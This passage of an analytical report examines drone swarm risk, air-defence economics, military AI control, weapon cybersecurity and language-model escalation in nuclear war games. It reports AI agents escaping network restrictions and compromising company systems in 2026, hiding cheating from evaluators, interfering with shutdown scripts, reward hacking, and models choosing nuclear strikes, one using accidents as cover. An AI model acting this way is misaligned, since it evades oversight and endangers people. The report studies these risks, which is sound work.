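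The Ukrainian data don't fit this model well. Anokhin found that Russia's largest raids generally had the lowest success rates. On the night of 26 December 2025, for example, only 25 of the 519 drones Russia launched got through, about 5%, compared with 17% for the whole month. The larger share of decoys in big raids doesn't explain the difference, because the success rate was also unusually low for strike drones alone. Some of these raids went deep into Ukraine, so the drones had to pass more defences. Ukraine could apparently engage more than 500 drones in a night, and Russia hadn't reached the point where every extra drone gets through.

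Large raids can still help an attacker in a way that the drones' success rate doesn't measure. Anokhin thinks the drones' main purpose is to use up defences so that the much more expensive missiles in the same attack get through. If so, the benefit would appear as a lower interception rate for missiles, and earlier raids would have caused some of Ukraine's shortage.

A defence that can handle 500 drones may also be useless against far more. The attack on 100,000 people that Aguirre describes would involve 200,000 drones, almost 300 times as many as Russia sent in its largest raid of November 2026. A country that could stop 1,000 drones in a night would stop 0.5% of them. Ukraine's record therefore offers little reassurance if somebody could launch all 200,000 at once. To do that with long-range drones, Russia would have to save up all those it would otherwise launch over more than two and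 a half years, and Ukraine could look for the stores and attack them.

### The price of stopping a drone

A defence can also fail because it costs too much. CSIS puts the price of a Patriot missile at around $4 million. A Shahed probably costs tens of thousands of dollars. If it costs $40,000, a defender who used one Patriot per Shahed would spend 100 times as much as the attacker.

Ukraine has largely escaped this problem by building interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones and cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. Ukrainian officials told CSIS's readers much the same story from two directions: factories made more than 100,000 of them in 2025, and over 60% succeed in combat. The average cost of stopping one drone is the price of an interceptor divided by its success rate:

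*$3,000 ÷ 0.6 = $5,000*

That is an eighth of the assumed price of a Shahed, so the cost advantage moves from the attacker to the defender. The calculation leaves out crews, radars and interceptors that never reach a target, which together could cost more than the interceptors it does count.

Faster drones partly reduce this advantage. Quwa reports that mobile teams, the cheapest part of Ukraine's air defence, are much less useful against jet-powered drones, so Ukraine has to use interceptor drones and more expensive missiles. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) cites operators who told the BBC that some jet-powered drones are also too fast for the interceptors. But a jet-powered drone presumably also costs Russia more than a propeller drone.

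Interceptor drones help much less against the very cheap weapons that Russell and Aguirre have in mind. If stopping each drone costs $5,000, a defender would spend 50 times as much as an attacker whose drones cost $100, and ten times as much if they cost $500. The defender would need something that can stop many drones at little extra cost, such as jamming, though jamming works less well against autonomous drones. Ukraine's defence ministry said the country stopped more than 43,000 small battlefield drones in October 2026, but it did not say how many Russia launched, so the interception rate is unknown.

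Comparing prices can also mislead, because a defender pays to prevent damage. A $4 million missile is good value if it saves a power station or an occupied block of flats. The price matters most when the defender runs out of money or missiles, as Ukraine has with Patriots.

Automation may help defenders more than attackers. CSIS expects onboard AI to recognise targets, navigate despite jamming and divide incoming drones among the interceptors. Ukraine's defence depends on large numbers of trained operators, and software could let each of them control more interceptors. Russell's argument that autonomy removes the need for pilots therefore applies to defence too. A drone against the sky is also easier for software to recognise than a soldier among civilians, although mistakes in the air can still be serious, as with the three F-15Es.

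### Whether growth on both sides favours the attacker

If both sides automate and build more, the outcome depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes with scale. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe keep the ratio between the two sides' spending fixed and ask who gains when both spend more. They find that in several kinds of conflict, growth in spending first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

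A border illustrates their explanation. When both armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole line, and the attacker can concentrate on a gap. For the same reason, a wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one. As the armies grow, larger attacks get through at first. But the border has a fixed length, so a big enough defending army can eventually man all of it as densely as is useful. The attacker then has no gap left, and the defender has the advantage of fighting from prepared positions.

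Missile defence probably never reaches that second stage, they argue. They use a standard formula for missiles fired at a ship:

*expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)*

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose 100 missiles face 200 interceptors, *P* is 50% and every surviving missile hits. Each missile has to survive two interceptors, so 25 hit. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, the defence still stops 75% of the missiles, but 250 hit. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air around the ship with interceptors, which would start to get in each other's way.

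Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, because defending drones could hover, coordinate closely and attack several intruders one after another. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that very large defending swarms would eventually gain the advantage. They also assume that swarms defend mainly against other swarms, and acknowledge that their argument matters less if guns or other weapons do most of the defending.

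Ukraine seems to be in the stage where gaps in coverage matter. In December 2025 its forces received almost 950 interceptor drones a day, more than five for each of the about 166 drones Russia launched daily. If five interceptors could engage each drone, each with an independent 60% chance of success, only 1% of the drones would get through. In fact 17% did. Some of the new interceptors were probably still in storage, but the difference suggests that numbers were not the main limit. An interceptor helps only if it is in the right area with a trained crew and radar has found the drone in time.

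More interceptors would close some of these gaps, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory predicts. Better radar and software would also close some of them, without any increase in numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of better technology, and the technology on both sides has changed as fast as the numbers.

### Military bases and cities

Covering every gap in air defences is much easier at a military base than in a city. A base occupies a small area, and its commander can put aircraft under cover and people in shelters. A country has many cities, each with far more to protect, and few governments could give all of them the defences of an important air base. Interception rates can therefore differ widely between places even when the national rate is high.

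Even so, the drones that got through to Ukraine's towns have killed far fewer people than estimates for anti-personnel swarms assume. By one count, in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), Russian strikes killed 534 civilians in October 2026. About 1,600 strike drones got through that month. If drones had caused all the deaths, they would have killed one person for every three that got through. The real rate must be lower, because Russia also uses missiles and bombs. It dropped more than 1,600 aerial bombs in one week of November.

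At one death for every three drones that got through, and with October's interception rate, killing a million people would take about 12 million long-range drones. Russia would need more than 150 years to launch that many at its October pace. This estimate doesn't apply to weapons built to hunt people, since Russia aims many of its drones at power stations and transport, and residents take shelter when they hear the sirens. But it shows how far the most intense drone campaign in history is from a global catastrophe. Even so, one bombardment of Kyiv in August 2026 killed 15 people overnight, and drones killed two more the next day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

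In the war in Ukraine, the interception rate for jet-powered drones now matters more than a moderate rise in production. The official October figures imply that Russia launched about 4,000 jets that month. Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026) counts 180 in all of 2025. Of 4,000 jets, about 1,360 get through at October's interception rate and about 900 at late November's. If Ukraine stopped jets as often as other drones, the number would fall to 360, and Russia would have to launch almost four times as many jets to do the damage it did in October.

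The decisive trend for mass killing with small drones would be how the cost of getting a drone within reach of people in a distant city changes relative to the cost of stopping it there. Factories already make the drones cheaply. The sceptics would lose their best remaining argument if carrying drones long distances also became cheap while each interception still cost thousands of dollars.

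## Whether small groups or AI systems could gain control of such weapons

Armed groups have used missiles and drones for years, and their deadliest single strike killed about 300 people. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI system took control of a weapon against its owner's wishes. This history could be a poor guide to the future, because autonomy reduces the number of trained people an attack needs and armed forces are connecting more of their weapons to AI software.

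### What armed groups have done with missiles and drones

The deadliest strike, probably a mistake, came in July 2014, when a missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine destroyed a Malaysian airliner, Flight MH17, and killed all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court later found that the launcher had come from Russia but did not establish who fired the missile, so the crew may have been Russian soldiers.

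The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have one of the longest records of such attacks. Yemen's government blamed them for a missile strike on an army camp in Marib in January 2020 that killed more than 110 soldiers, though they never claimed it. Their long-range attacks on cities have killed far fewer people, including three in Abu Dhabi in January 2022 and one in Tel Aviv in July 2024. From November 2023 they also attacked more than 100 merchant ships. Those attacks killed fewer than 20 sailors but caused large economic damage because they led many companies to send their ships around Africa.

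Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had far more weapons, with outside estimates ranging from about 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles before its 2023–2024 war with Israel. Over nearly 14 months, it fired thousands of them, along with many drones, and killed fewer than 50 civilians in Israel. Its deadliest drone attack, in October 2024, killed four soldiers at a base. Israel had evacuated towns near the border, shot down many of the rockets and bombed Hezbollah's stores. These measures partly explain the low toll, and few countries are as well protected.

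Drone attacks in Syria and Sudan were deadlier. In October 2023, drones attacked a military academy in the Syrian city of Homs. The government counted 89 dead, and other counts were higher. No group claimed the attack. In December 2025, strikes blamed on the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, hit the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, many of them children.

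Most of the powerful weapons came from states. Iran armed and trained Hezbollah, and UN investigators have traced many Houthi weapons to Iran, which denies supplying them. The Houthis also took over missiles from the Yemeni army and now assemble drones from imported parts, so they no longer depend completely on Iran. The United Arab Emirates denies reports that it arms the Rapid Support Forces.

Islamic State had no such supplier. It flew small commercial drones against Iraqi and Kurdish forces in 2016 and 2017, and these usually killed or wounded a few people at a time. In July 2016 it killed more than 300 people in Baghdad with a single lorry bomb.

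None of these attacks came close to the toll of 11 September 2001, when 19 men without AI or a state's missiles hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. That is ten times the toll of MH17, and more than 150 victims for each hijacker. A few people could kill thousands long before autonomous drones became a concern. But the hijackers relied on weaknesses in airline security that governments soon reduced, and no group has repeated the attack on that scale.

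The attack also shows that the worst case so far is not a limit. Before 2001, no terrorist attack had killed more than a few hundred people. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". In a hypothetical example, a hundred attacks that kill ten people each cause 1,000 deaths. A 1% chance of one attack that kills 100,000 people adds another 1,000 expected deaths, but there is a 99% chance that the historical record would not include such an attack.

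Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and that insurers then estimate their probability and cost. They expect this to correct both complacency and excessive pessimism, because a detailed story makes implausible steps easier to see. For a mass attack by a small group, those steps would include obtaining the weapons and keeping them secret.

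### Which limits autonomy would remove

The need for pilots, which Russell stresses, can't be the main limit on the Houthis or Hezbollah, which have tens of thousands of fighters and could train more of them as pilots. It could seriously limit a small cell that wants to strike all at once.

At Aguirre's rates, such a cell would need 6,000 drones, costing $1.2 million, to kill 3,000 people. That is more than twice what the 11 September plot cost, but a well-funded group could raise the money if his prices are right. It would still have to obtain thousands of armed drones.

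Autonomy would make a plot easier to keep secret in one way, because fewer people would need to know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, a plot with 100 pilots would stay secret about 37% of the time, and a plot with ten people about 90% of the time. But the group would still have to buy, arm, store and move the drones, and each of these steps becomes more conspicuous as the number of drones grows.

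Lack of skill is a weaker barrier for small groups than it used to be. Maas and colleagues suggest that the need for computing hardware and expertise to train advanced AI could slow its spread. That applies to the largest models, but simple targeting software for small drones is already cheap in Ukraine. However, cheap kits failed for untrained Ukrainian units even though they had help from army engineers. A group working in secret also couldn't easily test its drones under realistic conditions.

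Getting the weapons therefore looks like the hardest step, unless a government supplies them. Scharre expects governments to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but the Houthis and Hezbollah got theirs largely because a government wanted them armed. A supplier has reasons to hold back its most dangerous weapons, especially those that could kill thousands, because other states could trace them and retaliate. But the downing of MH17 shows that a supplier may not foresee how people will use the weapons it sends.

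Groups can also capture weapons. The Taliban took over dozens of aircraft when the Afghan government fell in 2021, but had few pilots and mechanics of their own and had to rely on people from the old air force. A captured stock of autonomous drones might need far fewer skilled people. Autonomy would help an armed group most in this case, because the group would no longer have to acquire drones in secret. Its opponents could design their drones not to work without authorisation, though a collapsing army might not protect the means of authorising them.

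Maas and colleagues also consider attacks on infrastructure that many countries depend on, which might do more harm indirectly than directly. They note that drones have already hit oil pipelines and airports in the Yemen war, and that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons. They doubt that the indirect harm would reach a million deaths. The Houthi campaign against shipping is consistent with that, though nobody has counted the people in poor countries who may have suffered from higher prices.

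### Control that armed forces give to AI

An AI system could gain control of weapons if people give it access or if it seizes access itself. Giving it access requires no security breach. The US military already uses a language model inside Maven, its targeting software, and the Pentagon's AI chief said use of Maven surged for the strikes on Iran, according to a headline carried by PubKGroup's *GAO Highlights Key Tech Security Efforts—and Gaps—at DOD*.

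The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of scientific evidence by a large international group of experts, describes three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: the importance of the systems it works with, the channels through which it can act on the world, and the actions it is allowed to take. Maven works with very important systems, but the Pentagon says it is only allowed to propose targets, whereas the software in the new uncrewed fighters is allowed to carry out an attack once a person has ordered it.

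Armed forces can widen these permissions by changing an order or a setting. The report warns that organisations may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, including limits on permissions and access, when these are costly or slow to develop. The warning is about AI in general, but a commander who fears that the enemy reacts faster has a similar incentive.

Giving an AI system access to weapons is not in itself a loss of control, because whoever granted the access can withdraw it. Withdrawing it becomes harder once an organisation depends on the software. An army that cut its targeting staff as far as the Maven exercise suggested was possible would lose most of its ability to find targets if it switched off the software during a war. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts such passive surrender as loss of control, along with cases in which AI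 systems actively undermine their overseers.

### How well armed forces protect their weapons

The best public evidence on whether attackers could seize control of weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that testers playing an enemy had taken control of weapon systems under development. They used relatively simple tools and mostly went undetected. Officials in the programmes GAO visited believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

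GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover the full range of threats. However, GAO interviewed only nine programme offices and did not choose them as a representative sample. The findings show that serious weaknesses were common in the systems tested, but not what share of all American weapons an intruder could have controlled.

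Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported more testing and better guidance. It also found that three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Army issued guidance on including such requirements in contracts in 2022. The Navy told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish its own guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO recommended it.

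GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than the year before had completed key cybersecurity assessments by the recommended stage. Among programmes meant to deliver weapons quickly, four out of 19 had done so or planned to, compared with three out of 12 a year earlier. The fall from 25% to 21% means little with so few programmes, but about four in five were still not following the guidance in force at the time. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", in which a network checks every access attempt, even from inside, although more were applying its principles than in 2025.

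These figures cover when programmes test their weapons. Some will test later, when flaws are harder to fix, but a late test doesn't prove that a weapon is insecure. GAO's 2026 assessment doesn't report how often testers took control of weapons, so it can't show whether American weapons have become harder to break into since 2018. There are no comparable public audits of Russian or Chinese weapons.

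Taking control of one system in a test is also much less than commanding an army. Suppose a country has five fleets of armed drones, and an intruder has a 10% chance of taking control of each. If the fleets use separate software and the chances are independent, the intruder has one chance in 100,000 of controlling all five. If one program commands all five, the chance could be as high as 10%. Armed forces have good military reasons to link more weapons to the same software, but doing so would make a single break-in much more dangerous.

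### What the 2026 incidents changed

According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and no human directed the individual steps.

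The incident shows that AI agents can enter an outside organisation's real computers without anyone telling them to. It does not show that they could enter a military network or operate a weapon, or that they would try to. The companies' systems were civilian, and the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to study AI outside the military. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Armed forces may guard their networks more carefully, but GAO found basic failings in weapon systems too.

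Before these events, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Its main reasons were that AI agents still failed on long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, and that most attempts to undermine oversight had occurred in laboratories, where the systems usually made basic mistakes or were caught.

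The report also recorded deep disagreement among experts. Some think AI could cause human extinction. Others think that it will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Several later publications repeat the report's judgement. The Singapore Consensus said in August that capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* said much the same in September. Both cite the report, so they are not independent confirmation.

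The UN panel was more worried in its September assessment. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the Safety Report, said that the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This doesn't directly contradict the Safety Report, because people stopped the agents and regained control. The panel also defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

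The February judgement therefore still holds under the report's definition, but the evidence behind it has weakened. Agents have now evaded restrictions outside a laboratory and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. The report's figures on self-copying came from two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. The report also said that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even at that rate, it would have doubled again by the time of the panel's brief.

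Armed forces can control an AI system's environment, including its access to weapons, more directly than its capability or goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 50% chance of being capable enough to misuse a drone fleet, a 10% chance of having a goal that leads it to try, and a 2% chance of finding a way in. If these are independent, the overall chance is 0.1%. If the armed forces have already put the system in charge of the fleet, it doesn't need to break in, so the chance rises to 5%, and better network security would not lower it. The real difference between the two cases would probably be smaller, because a more capable system would also be better at breaking in.

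## Whether AI systems err or escalate when they direct force

An AI system in charge of weapons can do harm without a hostile goal, by misreading a sensor or a situation. People make such mistakes too, but software makes the same mistake in every weapon that runs it, and keeps making it until somebody notices. Automated weapons have already killed people by misclassifying targets. The evidence on escalation comes mostly from simulations, in which language models have readily threatened nuclear attacks and, under some rules, carried them out.

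### The same fault in every copy

Suppose a thousand soldiers each have to decide whether to shoot, and each has a 1% chance of shooting a civilian by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will do so, and the number will almost never exceed 25. Now suppose a thousand drones run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes them misread this situation. The average is still ten wrong attacks, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. Comparing only the average error rates of soldiers and machines would miss this difference.

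Real drones fall somewhere in between, since they see their targets from different angles and won't all fail together. But shared software also makes a second check less useful. If two independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, both will miss the same error only one time in a hundred, whereas two copies of a program that fail on the same images will still miss one in ten.

The harm also depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed:

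*wrong attacks = attacks per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops them*

If AI systems carry out 100 attacks an hour and 5% are wrong, they will make 30 wrong attacks if the fault goes unnoticed for six hours, and five if someone notices it after one. In war the delay could be long, because people might not inspect what a drone hit a hundred miles behind the front. Once engineers have found the fault, though, they can correct every copy of the software at about the same time, which is much faster than retraining thousands of soldiers.

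### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. A Patriot's computer tracks objects on radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It can then fire by itself or leave the decision to the crew. The computer used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the shootings are evidence about automation in general.

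On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that asks friendly aircraft to identify themselves, so the crew fired in what they thought was self-defence and killed both airmen. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

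A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked communications that could have given its crew more information about the wider situation. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had operated largely automatically, and recommended giving their operators more control.

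The Tornado case shows the risk of relying on a human in the loop. The crew chose to fire, but they had a minute to decide and little information from any source other than the machine they were supposed to check.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 allied sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. However, the US Army credited them with destroying only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven targets they hit were friendly. A tiny error rate can produce a large share of wrong targets when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Peacetime tests could hardly have revealed an error this rare.

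### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

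Petrov's doubt also made sense statistically. If a warning system detects every real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

*a / (a + f)*

where *a* is the chance of an attack that night and *f* is the chance of a false alarm. With invented values of one in 100,000 for an attack and one in 1,000 for a false alarm, only about 1% of alarms would be real. But if a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 100, about 91% would be. An officer has more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, which is also when a false one is most dangerous.

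Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, since he did not control any missiles and his superiors might have dismissed the warning themselves. His case also doesn't show that people usually catch such errors. He had a second set of sensors and a reason to distrust the first, while the Patriot crew had neither. Some of the American staff who prepared the strike on Minab expected their software to flag old intelligence. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias".

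### Failures seen in weapons and in other AI systems

Machine learning adds other ways to fail. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list nine risks. The evidence for them varies widely:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Where people have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Nobody can tell why the system acted as it did | Weapons research: the AI in the X-62A test jet surprised its testers |
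| Immeasurability | Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for | Weapons: the Patriot shootings, in a simpler form |
| Degradation | The world changes and the software becomes less accurate | Commercial AI; likely in weapons, but with little public evidence |
| Poor grasp of human values | The system follows an order in an unacceptable way | Other AI systems |
| Reward hacking | The system raises its score without doing the task | Game-playing programs and AI agents |
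| Specification gaming | The system exploits a loophole in its rules | Game-playing programs and AI agents |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The system learned a goal that matched the right one only in training | Game-playing programs |
| Deceptive alignment | The system behaves well only under supervision | Partial signs in laboratory tests of language models |
| Stop-button problem | The system resists being switched off | Laboratory tests of language models |

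The best-documented failure in weapons is misclassification, which Colijn and Podar attribute to opaque software. Examples include the Patriot cases, a Russian Lancet drone that veered away from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris, and Ukrainian software that mistook puddles for vehicles.

There are well-documented cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal in games. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat race, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the course. In another experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. Colijn and Podar imagine a military equivalent, a system that is supposed to reduce the sound of gunfire but attacks building sites and fireworks.

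All their battlefield examples are invented, as was a story that spread widely in 2023 about a simulated American drone that killed its operator because he kept calling off its attacks. The Air Force colonel who told the story later said it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run such a simulation.

Colijn and Podar's conclusion that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons is too sweeping, because several of the risks they describe depend on the software. A small drone whose program doesn't change in flight can't learn to resist a recall on the way to its target. It is much more likely to miss the order because jamming has cut the radio link, and armies want autonomy partly so that drones keep going when that happens. Resistance to shutdown is more of a concern with language models, since some have interfered with shutdown scripts in tests. Armed forces use such models in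 headquarters, so how the models handle a crisis matters more than whether they can fly a drone.

### Language models in nuclear crises

In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

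In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other for longer. Each game was a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear threats and attacks also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

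At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the models at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which are aimed at the opponent's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions that the accident rule then raised to the maximum. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he states clearly in the main text that it did not.

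After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of all actions. Some models also used accidents to their advantage. Claude, for instance, reasoned that its own unintended escalation could serve as cover for a deliberate one.

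Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it fairly safe. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

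### How much the rules explain

The rules of Payne's games favoured escalation. Victory depended on territory rather than on how many people survived. A player that made concessions would normally lose territory, so a model trying to win would have had little reason to back down. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. It counts 46 accidents, or about 7% of all actions. They explain two of the three all-out wars, but were probably too few to explain why the models used tactical weapons in nearly every game.

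The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military targets, or anything worse, in at most 11% of its actions. That is consistent with the 95% figure, because the two sides together took about 31 actions in an average game. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

*1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%*

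The headline figure covers whole games, so it makes the models seem more likely to use nuclear weapons in any single turn than they were. It is still relevant because one nuclear strike in a real crisis could start a nuclear war.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a government should do in 151 scenarios. They varied which country had the leading role and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. In those, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, 8–22% of the time depending on the model.

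GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, almost never recommended a nuclear strike when asked a single question, yet it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. The rules and the pressure of a continuing contest evidently matter a great deal. Low rates can also add up over a long crisis. A model with a 2% chance of choosing a strike at each of 31 independent decisions would choose at least one about 47% of the time.

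The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for a considered recommendation. The models also chose nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States.

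### Whether a game without stakes predicts anything

Common Dreams quotes a comment that Payne's models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at nuclear war, despite reminders of its consequences. Perhaps they treated it as a game, in which a model loses nothing if it destroys the world.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce evidence about language models and not about how human leaders would behave. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, given the text available for training them. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, where the companies that train models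 can't collect them.

Their objection is strong against using these games to predict a crisis between people, but weaker here, because the question is how the models themselves behave. A model in a real headquarters would have no more at stake than in the game, and would have been trained on the same books. Human players in war games don't face real deaths either, though they can imagine them and may be afraid.

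The games are still a poor guide to how often a model would escalate in practice. A military system would have different instructions, better information and people who could reject its advice. Companies have also replaced the models used in both studies with newer ones. Neither study has a human comparison group, so they can't show whether officers given the same choices would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

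The safest conclusion from these studies is that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. This is relevant to Scharre's flash war, but the games were played in turns, so they did not test whether machines would escalate too fast for people to intervene.

### Six routes from AI to nuclear war

AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody lets it control a nuclear weapon. Maas and colleagues describe six routes:

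- **Automated decisions.** A government could let AI authorise a launch or choose targets after a launch order. Few governments seem interested, but the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch its missiles with very little human involvement if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost.
- **Pressure on leaders.** AI could speed up a conflict and leave less time to think. Leaders might rush even if they only believed that the enemy's AI was faster.
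- **Failures in supporting systems.** Nuclear forces depend on electricity grids, intelligence networks and vehicles that carry warheads, and AI could fail in any of these.
- **False information.** AI could help to spread convincing falsehoods during a crisis. A third party could use them to provoke a war between two nuclear powers.
- **Attacks on computer networks.** AI could help intruders to disrupt nuclear command systems. A government might also mistake an attack on its conventional forces' network for an attack on its nuclear ones.
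- **Fear of a first strike.** Autonomous drones that track submarines could convince one side that it can destroy the other's nuclear weapons. The other side might then fire first for fear of losing them.

Maas and colleagues consider this a greater risk than drone swarms, mainly because the weapons already exist. Somebody would have to build and deliver millions of drones to kill a million people, whereas an American nuclear war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million with the arsenal of the time. They also cite an estimate that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs could damage harvests enough to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute the models behind such estimates.

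If AI raised the yearly chance of a war on the scale of the 1962 plan by 0.01 percentage points, it would add as many expected deaths as a 28.5% yearly chance of a swarm attack that killed 100,000 people.

Nobody knows whether AI increases the risk that much, or at all. Better sensors might have prevented the false alarm of 1983. Maas and colleagues reply that automated safeguards can also make a system more complicated and harder to understand, and encourage people to trust it too much.

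According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers automated launch but not the other five routes, which can leave the decision with a person but give that person less time or reliable information to make it. A leader in that position would have the final say, as the Patriot crew did, but might be no better than the crew at spotting a mistake.

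## Whether limits on autonomy would reduce the damage

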